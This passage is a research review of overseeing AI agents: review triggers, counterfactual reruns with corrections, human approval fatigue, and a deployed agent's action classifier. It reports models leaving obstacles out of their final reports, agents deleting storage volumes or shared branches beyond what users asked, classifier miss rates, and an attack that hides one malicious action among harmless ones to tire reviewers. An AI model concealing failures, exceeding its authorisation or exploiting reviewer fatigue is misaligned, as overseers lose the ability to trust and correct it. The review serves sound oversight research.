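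Ranking verdicts better by confidence does not always reduce human review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence ranked its verdicts better, yet Qwen needed review of 61.9% of cases and MiniMax 33.9%. The nearest usable threshold for Qwen sent far more cases to review than the target required. An agent that reports only a few confidence values, such as 90% and 95%, gives its overseer few thresholds to choose from. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person.

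The percentages also depend on the assumed reviewer. If clinicians reliably caught fewer errors than assumed, R would fall most for the systems that rely most on review. Because review comes after the audit, the method suits only work whose results can wait.

### Obstacles that the agent leaves out

Stated confidence, questions and final reports all depend on what the agent discloses. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

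A user who reads only the final report of such a run has no reason to open the record. A rule that triggers review whenever the agent reports a problem would also miss the run. The missing file should still appear in the record as a failed command, so a program that checks the results of tool calls could catch it without the agent's cooperation. But the program would also flag many failed commands that the agent had handled properly.

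### The labelled step and the step where help works

Even a method that always identifies the labelled step might send a reviewer to the wrong place, because many runs contain more than one error. *CatchBench* notes that a run may contain poor steps besides the decisive one, and it describes a collection called TRAIL in which annotators marked 841 errors in 148 runs, nearly six per run. Correcting one error may leave others that still make the run fail. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) therefore labels every step that contributed to a failure. Its annotators had to settle ambiguous cases by discussion, such as failures that either faulty reasoning or an unhelpful tool result could explain.

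Annotators can also disagree about where a failure begins. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 88 Who&When runs, and in 37 of them it placed the origin of the failure before the step that humans had marked as decisive. Both answers can be reasonable, because the origin is where the agent's beliefs or plans went wrong, while the decisive step is the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. But the human annotators chose the decisive step by reading the record, without testing whether correcting it would have prevented the failure.

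Some failures were not caused by any agent's step. In 26 of the 58 runs by the hand-built team, a content filter stopped the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, and the surrounding software then submitted an answer that no agent had written. For 21 of these runs, the label names an agent other than the orchestrator as responsible. A better decision at the labelled step might not have prevented the crash.

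The best moment for help can also come after the error. Wang and colleagues found that in 72% of 95 failed runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A reviewer who saw that evidence might have rescued the run long after the labelled step. Restoring the agent's earlier state is not always enough, because in 56 of the runs the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have repeated.

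In the invented run of 200 steps, suppose the agent lists the storage volumes at call 97 and notes that one holds leftover test data. An annotator who knows how the run ended would probably mark call 97 as the decisive error. A reviewer at that moment would see a harmless listing and a plausible note. At call 143, the same reviewer would see a request to delete the volume and have an obvious reason to check what it holds. Only repeated runs with each correction could determine whether correcting the agent at call 97, at call 143 or somewhere in between would save the most runs.

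## Language-model agents: rerunning episodes with a correction at each step

An engineer could test whether a correction at call 97 or call 143 would have saved the customers' records. The engineer would restore the trial copy of the software to its state just before one of those calls, insert the correction, let the agent finish and check the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual rerun. They repeat it at different steps and compare the outcomes. This requires an environment that a computer can restore exactly, such as a simulated shop or household.

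Rerunning an episode with a correction tests a review trigger more directly than an annotator's label does, because it measures how much the correction changes the outcome. Reruns can reveal several good places for a correction in one run. Researchers can also add corrections to runs that would have succeeded and measure how much harm they do.

### Separating the correction from the second chance

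An agent may succeed in a rerun only because it had another try. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) examined 536 failed runs by teams of agents and found that full reruns changed outcomes in both directions. Methods meant to repair the failures worked mainly by giving the agents a fresh attempt, and in one case the new answer passed although the original fault remained.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measures how much a correction helps by comparing it with a rerun of the agent's original action. The agents handle refunds, recalls and stock corrections for a simulated retailer. Another model reads a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, checks that every earlier result matches the original record, carries out the replacement and lets the agent finish. It does this five times with the replacement and five times with the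 original action, then subtracts the second success rate from the first. If the agent succeeds four times with the replacement and once with the original, the correction gains 60 percentage points. The comparison is needed because agents sometimes succeed on a rerun without any correction. When the software replayed the original action at a random step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time.

The best of 13 models gained 51.3 points across 62 failed runs, although none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. Canale and Soulis also scored each model the way a label-based benchmark would, by how often it chose the step that most other models chose. GPT-6 Astra came first on this measure but eighth on repairs. Across the models, scores on this measure predicted success at repairs only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.43.

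### A correction at every step

Li and colleagues corrected 1,864 runs at every step except the last, rather than letting a model choose the step. Two agents, built on the open models Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, each attempted 258 tasks in the simulated phone apps of AppWorld, 274 chores in ALFWorld and 400 purchases in WebShop, a simulated online store. Trying four kinds of correction at each step produced about 82,000 continuations, with roughly 11 steps corrected per run.

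Each correction is a message inserted before the agent's next step. In reflection, the agent's own model compares its progress with the goal. In critic feedback, a critic checks the work in a copy of the environment and suggests a better next action if it finds a problem. In stronger-model assistance, a stronger model chooses the next action. In memory-based guidance, the agent's model compares the run with a list of failures from other tasks and suggests what to do next.

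At each step, the researchers also computed 14 uncertainty estimators from the agent's token probabilities. One of them, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own step is right.

Together, the 14 signals detected failed AppWorld runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. To test whether the same signals could also find the right step, Li and colleagues ranked them by detection (how well a signal's average over a run separated failures from successes) and by localization (how well the signal placed the helpful steps of a failed run above the rest). The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen, so a signal's success at detection is no reason to trust it to pick the step. With only 14 signals, even −0.41 could be chance, and the results do not show that good detectors are bad at localization.

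P(True) illustrates the gap. It was among the weakest detectors for Gemma, and for Qwen it was slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.44. Yet it was the only signal the paper singles out as consistently aligned with helpful steps, for all four corrections and both agents. This alignment was still weak. Within a failed run, the median correlation between P(True) and the benefit of memory-based guidance was +0.15, and every signal had a negative correlation in at least a quarter of the runs.

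The four corrections also worked best at different steps. Which runs could be saved was moderately correlated across corrections (0.17 to 0.66), but the best place to intervene was almost uncorrelated (0.02 to 0.19). There may therefore be no single critical step that a score could identify, because the best step depends on the kind of help available.

### Learning the value of a correction

Li and colleagues used the measured outcomes to train a monitor called VoS, for "value of steering". It uses the 14 signals and the step number to predict how much a correction at each step would change the final score. The training data include successful runs as well as failed ones, so VoS can also predict where a correction would do harm. The version reported here always uses memory-based guidance, because choosing among the four corrections at each step brought no improvement.

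The monitor intervenes only when a predicted value exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set using a cap on harm. Suppose the training data contain 200 successful runs and the cap is 10%. The researchers find the highest predicted value in each of those runs and set the threshold so that only 20 of the runs exceed it. They try caps of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% on the training data and keep the one with the best final score. The cap limits how many successful runs the monitor disturbs, whether or not the disturbance makes them fail, and it is not guaranteed to hold exactly on new runs.

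The monitor can intervene during a run, at the first step above the threshold, or wait until the run ends and restart from the best step before anyone accepts the result. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, or the average purchase score for WebShop.

| Benchmark and agent | No correction | VoS during the run | VoS after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
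| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 71.1 | 78.4 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 65.6 | 67.1 |

VoS improved the score in all 12 settings, by an average of 7.8 points. It beat the strongest of five existing uncertainty-based triggers in 11 of them, and its average lead was 2.9 points. Nearly half of the total gain came from the two settings with Qwen on ALFWorld, and the average gain over the other ten was 4.9 points. Simply correcting every run once at a fixed step would have raised Qwen's ALFWorld score to 69.0. On AppWorld, however, the same policy lowered Qwen's score by 9.9 points, so deciding when to leave a run alone was valuable there.

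Part of the gain came from rerunning the episode rather than from the correction. A failed run can only improve when repeated and a fully successful one can only get worse, so comparing a corrected run with its original overstates both recovery and harm. Li and colleagues controlled for this by subtracting the effect of restarting at the same step without a message. VoS remained the best method in 10 of the 12 settings, but Gemma's after-the-run gain on ALFWorld fell from 10.7 points to 5.0, and Qwen's during-the-run gain on AppWorld disappeared.

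The researchers then changed only what the monitor learned to predict. The table shows the results for Gemma on AppWorld, where the agent completed 69.0% of tasks without correction.

| What the monitor learned to predict | During the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the run fails | 72.5 | 69.3 |
| Whether a correction helps, yes or no | 72.1 | 70.8 |
| Whether the step is correct | 72.6 | 71.6 |
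| The chance of success without a correction | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| The measured change in score | 73.6 | 73.4 |

After the run, when the monitor can compare all the steps, learning from failures alone achieved almost nothing. During the run, the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated tests. Learning which steps were correct did not solve the problem either. In runs that a correction could save, the most helpful corrections came in the middle, but the first step that a judge marked as wrong usually came in the last third. A reviewer sent to that step would often have arrived too late. Correcting a step marked as wrong also gained less than correcting one marked as right.

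In other ablations, loosening the cap to let the monitor correct nearly every run reduced the gain in nine of the 12 settings. Self-evaluation with P(True) was the best single family of signals in nine settings, while a monitor with all 14 signals was within 1.2 points of the best in every setting. The agent's stated confidence was a poor substitute for these signals because Gemma's was 100% at 86% of its steps.

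The method requires token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. It also requires a new set of reruns for every combination of agent, task and correction.

### Recovery, disruption and the break-even point

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, show what can happen without a cap on harm. They trained a small language model as a critic to predict from each step whether the run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on steps from unseen tasks. When it predicted failure with more than 60% confidence, the software either undid the agent's last action or kept it and added a fixed warning to reconsider, which did not explain what was wrong. The critic could intervene up to three times in a run.

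On HotpotQA, adding the critic cut the accuracy of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 by 26 points, from 64% to 38%. GLM-4.7's accuracy fell by at most about four points, and did not fall under the best setting. Qwen-3-8B's accuracy fell by at least two points, even though the critic predicted that agent's failures best, with an AUROC of 0.98.

The change in success depends on three rates. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention. The recovery rate r is the share of those failing runs that intervention saves, and the disruption rate d is the share of successful runs that it spoils. Out of all runs, intervention saves p × r and spoils (1 − p) × d, so

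change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

Setting the change to zero gives p × r = (1 − p) × d, which rearranges to p × (r + d) = d. The break-even failure rate is therefore

p* = d / (r + d).

Intervention helps only if the agent fails more often than this. The HotpotQA results let readers calculate the rates for undoing the last action, because Vasudev and colleagues also report how many runs this would save if the critic intervened only in failing ones.

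| Agent | Failure rate without the critic | Recovery rate | Disruption rate | Break-even failure rate | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 43% | 18% | 18% | 49% | −2.3 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 16% | 9% | 36% | −1.6 points |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 36% | 11% | 47% | 81% | −26 points |

All three agents failed less often than their break-even rate, and MiniMax was far below it. The paper also lists recoveries and disruptions pooled over two benchmarks, but MiniMax's 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions cannot account for a 26-point loss.

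The disruptions came at the first or second step, in runs where the agent would have answered correctly at once. In one example, the agent knew the Cantonese slang term the question asked for, but after three interventions it gave the term in Chinese characters instead of the requested English spelling. MiniMax often kept searching until it ran out of steps, and the share of its runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

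Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agent's response to interruption matters more than the critic's accuracy. That is only partly right, because the disruption rate has two factors:

d = share of successful runs interrupted × share of those that the interruption spoils.

The critic interrupted far too many runs. In one pass over 100 questions, it intervened at least three times in 78 runs. Qwen would have answered 58 of the questions correctly without it, so the critic must have interrupted at least 36 runs that would have succeeded. A high AUROC did not prevent this because AUROC does not depend on where the threshold is set. The cap in VoS directly limits the share of successful runs that are interrupted. If a trigger interrupts 10% of successful runs and spoils half of those, d is 5%, though a stricter trigger will also save fewer failing runs.

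Timing still made little difference in this experiment. Qwen got 49% of answers correct with interventions at random steps, 51% with the critic intervening at the same rate, and 57% with no intervention. Even intervening only in failing runs would have raised the three agents' success rates by just 4.0 to 7.7 points. Always choosing the better of two complete runs would have raised them by 6.7 to 11.0 points.

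### The ALFWorld pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring the three rates in a small pilot before using a critic. They did this with Qwen-3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks, where the agent succeeded in only 10.7% of runs. The recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%, so

p* = 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) ≈ 0.82.

The observed failure rate of 89% was above this threshold. The predicted change in the success rate was 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 ≈ 0.047, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. Intervention helped even though it made more than half of the otherwise successful runs fail, because there were few such runs.

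The formula is an accounting identity, so the match between the predicted and observed gain in the pilot is not independent evidence. Testing the formula's predictions requires checking whether the pilot's rates hold for new tasks. On the full set of 202 tasks, Qwen's success rate without the critic was 5.8%. At that success rate, the pilot's rates imply a gain of about 8 points, but the actual gain was much smaller, between 1.1 and 2.8 points depending on the type of intervention.

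Small numbers may explain this. The pilot percentages are consistent with 150 runs, three per task, in which 16 succeeded and intervention turned nine of those successes into failures. With so few successes, the true disruption rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 77%. If an agent usually succeeds, its pilot will instead contain few failures from which to estimate the recovery rate.

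### Other experiments that compare both branches

Li and colleagues cite two earlier papers that also ran an agent with and without help from the same state. One of them, *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), studied when an agent should spend extra computation comparing possible actions. Its method, DIAL, chose steps at random during training so that no assumption about uncertainty affected the data. The researchers then measured whether extra computation helped more when token entropy was high.

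The correlation between entropy and benefit differed in sign between models. On FEVER, a benchmark of claims to verify, it was −0.16 for Phi-3.5 and +0.43 for Llama-3.1. On APPS, a set of programming tasks, it was +0.32 for Qwen3 and −0.25 for Llama-3.1. Reversing what DIAL had learned lowered success by 23 to 37 points in three of the six environments.

*Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* attributes this to the source of the uncertainty, arguing that extra computation helps an agent that is choosing among several workable options but not one that lacks the information it needs. A test on HotpotQA supported only half of this account. Giving the agent the right evidence raised the correlation from −0.04 to +0.31, as predicted, but restricting the evidence also raised it, to +0.12, when the account predicted a fall.

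In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared three actions at the same point in ALFWorld runs: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert program, or quitting. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. The risk score could not separate runs that the expert program could save from those already lost. As with the agents' stated confidence, recalibrating the score did not help.

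They then trained the same monitor on different targets, as Li and colleagues later did. Regret, the value lost compared with the best action in hindsight, was 0.513 when the monitor was trained to predict failure and 0.094 when it was trained to predict the value of handing over. In a live test on 300 new tasks, a more detailed controller trained on the outcomes of intervention handed over to GPT-5.4 in 35% of runs, and 45% of all runs succeeded. A controller based on predicted failure handed over more often, in 48% of runs, but only 37% of all runs succeeded. The gains were small on two question-answering benchmarks where the only help was a second check by the same model, because choosing the moment well matters little if the help is weak.

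These experiments support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the risk of failure and the benefit of help are different quantities, and that measured outcomes are the better training target. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, reached a similar result with a different fault. They made an agent's information about its surroundings outdated or missing, and tested whether to refresh it. A policy trained on paired outcomes, with a limit on harm, raised success from 70.33% to 73.33% without interrupting any run whose information was correct. The net gain was nine successes in 300 runs, so the result is stronger evidence for the approach than for the size of its benefit.

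An error may not require intervention. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, identified 1,403 errors in recorded web and desktop tasks and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them without help. When an error does require intervention, the result depends on the kind of intervention. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent solved 66.6% of its tasks without intervention. Restarting it from scratch when a monitor predicted failure raised this only to 66.8%, while the paper's own recovery method raised it to 71.8%.

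These studies don't support a simple rule about when to intervene, because their tasks and corrections differed too much for a fixed position to work everywhere. Li and colleagues found that corrections helped most in the middle of runs, but Canale and Soulis found corrections there the least effective. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), all 244 rescued runs received their first intervention in the first third of the run, but early interventions also caused the disruptions on HotpotQA.

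### From automatic corrections to human reviewers

These corrections were fixed warnings or came from models, not people, and the models may have shared the agent's blind spots. A human reviewer might recover more runs by knowing something the agent does not, such as which storage volume holds customer records. But people also make poor corrections. In *Q-OIL*, the human action was often no better than the robot's, and every participant was less efficient when intervening than when demonstrating a task from the start.

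A person who receives an alarm can look at the step and approve it instead of correcting it. In most of the reruns, a trigger led straight to a correction, so each false alarm could spoil the run. With human review, a false alarm takes up the reviewer's attention but spoils the run only if the reviewer changes something that was right or causes a harmful delay. The values of r and d then also depend on how often reviewers miss real errors or reject sound actions.

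A live test by Canale and Soulis comes closest to this arrangement. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, a supervising model could approve the action or, once per run, replace it. Five supervisors were tested on 62 runs that were going to fail and 25 that were going to succeed, without being told which were which. They intervened in nearly all the failing runs and raised the success rate by 31 to 46 points compared with the control. They intervened in one to eight of the successful runs and did no measurable harm. A specific replacement from a supervisor that has read the record seems much safer than a generic warning, although the researchers had chosen runs whose outcomes were unusually stable.

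Models that were good at diagnosing failures were not always as good at supervising live runs. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points when it diagnosed finished runs that it knew had failed, but 30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. As a live supervisor, it tended to intervene too early by making the agent read a document, and the agent could still make the mistake afterward. The other three models tested in both roles showed no reliable difference. People who are good at auditing failures may also need separate testing as live reviewers.

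The agents in these experiments were mostly small or medium-sized, and stronger agents make fewer errors to correct. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect repeatable failures from an agent that completed 92% of its tasks, they found three in 210 attempts, and all three usually disappeared when the episode was rerun without a correction. At a failure rate of 8%, intervention raises average success only if the recovery rate is more than 11.5 times the disruption rate.

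Average success is also the wrong measure for rare disasters, because it gives a deleted database the same weight as a failed purchase. If a disaster is k times as bad as spoiling an ordinary run, intervention is worthwhile when p × r × k exceeds (1 − p) × d, where p is now the disaster rate and r the share of disasters prevented. Suppose one run in 1,000 would end in disaster, and review prevents half of these but spoils 1% of the other runs. Review would lower average success, but would still be worthwhile if a disaster were more than about 20 times as bad as a spoiled run. In practice, r is hard to estimate, because observing 50 disasters at that rate would take about 50,000 runs unless researchers created the dangerous situations deliberately.

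Replacing the automatic corrections with human ones would also take a lot of work. A table the size of Li and colleagues', with one human correction at each step, would require about 20,000 corrections, or about 1,700 hours at five minutes each. Zhang and colleagues found that a quarter of the extra branches, chosen where their monitor was most uncertain, preserved 92% of the gain, which suggests that a much smaller human study could be enough.

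## How well people review what agents put in front of them

Reruns show how much a correction at a given step would help, but a reviewer who receives an alarm must notice that something is wrong before they can correct it. In the formula for the value of a review, c is the chance that the reviewer corrects the error. Among people who oversee software agents, c can be close to zero.

### One dangerous command among routine requests

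The largest study of this is the vendor's test that Willison described, which Anthropic ran and details in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Through a research company, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked with the agent in an environment built for the study and answered its permission requests. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed.

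The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a setting in which a separate language model, the classifier, approves or blocks calls in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
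| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only six, or 5%, of those it allowed. That is too few for a precise estimate, but the testers seem to have helped least with the commands that the classifier allowed, where a second check was most needed.

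Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This decline fits approval fatigue, but unless the researchers randomized when the dangerous command appeared, some of it may have occurred because the late commands went mainly to testers who approved everything quickly and so reached 50 requests. Fatigue explains only a small part of the testers' failure to refuse dangerous commands, because they approved about five out of six even early in a session.

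The study has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no files or customers of their own to lose, so they may have read less carefully than an engineer would at work. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study doesn't show whether people become more careful after an alarm or a mistake. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless requests, so it is unclear whether they failed to recognize the danger or were reluctant to refuse anything. The result is therefore good evidence that people click through requests in such conditions, but weaker evidence about what a careful reviewer could catch. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure by hand.

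### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary work. This rate alone doesn't measure how carefully they review, because the 3% they refuse could include all the dangerous commands or none of them. Anthropic takes it as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but if only one request in a hundred deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

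Users respond very differently when the agent presents a plan before it starts work, and reject 39% of plans. This suggests people might oversee agents better by reviewing fewer, larger decisions. A plan describes the agent's intentions in ordinary language, and one plan may cover dozens of commands. However, people also reject plans because they prefer another design or forgot to mention a requirement, and rejecting a plan has little downside because the agent just revises it. The 39% therefore measures engagement rather than the number of errors people catch.

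A plan also leaves out whatever the agent decides later. The engineer in the invented run would have approved a plan to repair a failing test, and that plan would not have mentioned deleting a storage volume. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. Reviewing plans can catch misunderstandings about the goal, but dangerous calls still need a separate check.

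People may also approve requests because they cannot judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 31 reports, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Even a well-rested expert would have to open the script to judge the request. In such cases, showing the likely effect would help more than sending fewer requests. Being unable to judge a request is a less convincing explanation for the testers' approvals, because the planted commands were plainly dangerous.

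In 80 of the 290 reports, users had turned on automatic approval. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. When requests become too frequent, many users stop reviewing them, so c falls to zero for every step.

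### Confident reviewers and silent defects

People have more time to check finished work than to approve a command, which takes seconds, but they can still miss errors without realizing it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a defect that the supplied checks caught in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

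Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. For the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 about 79% of the time. Average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect. High confidence was therefore a poor sign of being right, as it was with the agents, and an organization could not use it to decide which reviews need a second opinion.

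Time spent was a better indicator of whether participants fixed the silent defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. But finding and repairing a defect takes time, so success may partly explain the longer sessions. Requiring everyone to spend ten minutes would not necessarily produce the same improvement.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got.

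| Stage of the review | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Obtained evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest loss came between the second and third stages, because many people made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent wrote a function to total a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero, would reveal the error, but rerunning the example would not.

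Most of these reviewers missed the defect even though they had only a single short function to review, so an importance or uncertainty score that only marks which step to examine may not be enough. An alarm might help more if it also described the risk, such as refunds that no test covers.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. About as many people made extra checks in both rounds, but the second-round checks were better targeted and participants understood the results more often. Practice may explain some of this improvement. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference.

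A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is suggestive at best. The overall success rate also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in one task and 8% in another.

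### Why people miss rare errors

A third of the tasks in that study contained a silent defect. Serious errors in ordinary agent runs are much rarer, and psychologists have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

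People could miss more targets because they become worse at telling targets from other objects, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. Sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The criterion is the amount of evidence a person requires before reporting a target. Suppose a searcher has a sensitivity of 3. With a lenient criterion, they might miss 7% of targets and raise a false alarm on 6.4% of the other images. With a stricter criterion and the same sensitivity, they would miss 30% of targets and raise false alarms on only 0.7%.

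*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one (their criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Radiologists and security officers shifted about as much as novices. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, and more than half of the eligible results lacked the data needed for the analysis.

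A strict criterion is the wrong one for reviewing agent actions, because a miss may destroy a database while a false alarm may waste only a minute. It makes sense if all errors are equally bad. In 1,000 images with ten targets, the lenient searcher in the example would make about 64 errors, nearly all of them false alarms. The strict searcher would make about ten errors, but three of them would be missed targets, compared with fewer than one for the lenient searcher.

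Feedback after every decision made the shift larger, probably because it kept confirming that most images contained no target. A user who approves hundreds of commands without any harm gets similar confirmation. But reading a command is a different task from searching an image, so the size of the effect may differ.

The rare-target effect is a second reason to select steps for review, besides saving time. If a detector removes most of the harmless steps, errors are more common among those that remain, and reviewers may become more willing to report them. The detector in the early example raises the share of real errors from one step in 200 to one flag in twelve, or about 8%, but Caruso and colleagues counted anything from 1% to 30% as low prevalence. Reviewers of these flags would still be searching for rare targets, and in runs with no fault, every flag would be a false alarm.

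*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven other attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses. Making people respond more slowly did not help, and neither did having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but they also increased false alarms.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reduced misses by planting targets among the ordinary images and following them with feedback, but mainly for the kind of target they had planted. Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar method for agents, in which an organization plants known errors, called canaries, to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers who practise on planted file deletions may not get better at noticing a leaked password.

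### A simulated reviewer who tires

If each review makes the next one less reliable, sending more steps to a person could make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explored this in a computer simulation with no human reviewers. Turan chose the fatigue curve instead of measuring it.

In the simulation, an automated guard gives each of 125 actions by a coding agent a risk score, and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability at the nth review is

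r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, reaching 60% at the 45th and staying at 20% from the 65th onward.

Lowering the guard's threshold lets fewer dangerous actions avoid review, but more of them reach a reviewer who is already tired. This reduces harm at first, but as the threshold keeps falling, the extra reviews start to cause more harm than they prevent.

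| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of harmless actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack did not succeed until about 100 harmless actions were added.

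Turan states that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The percentages also depend on an unusual set of 125 actions, 83 of which Turan labelled as needing approval or blocking. Dangerous actions are far rarer in ordinary work, so reviewing 64% of all actions there would mostly tire the reviewer with harmless ones. In the model, reviewers also never recover, and every review tires them equally.

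The most important assumption in Turan's simulation is that a fresh reviewer is perfect. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% late in it. If those figures reflect fatigue alone, fresh testers would have caught about 12 more of every hundred dangerous commands late in a session, and they would still have approved the other 83. Turan's simulation is a good reason to measure fatigue, but an organization can't use it to decide how many steps to send for review.

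### How deployed agents choose what to stop

Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which actions the mode checks. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also run without one, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control. A classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, unless the user has written a narrow rule that allows them.

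The classifier has more than 20 rules, which cover actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, rely on code or credentials the agent has no reason to trust, or affect systems and work that belong to others. It also assesses whether the user authorized the action. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague and the deletion was irreversible.

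The check has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and tends to block too much. If it flags an action, the classifier reasons through the same information before making a final decision. On 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees, the fast filter flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, and the full check blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, the full check missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone. With so few cases, the full check's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

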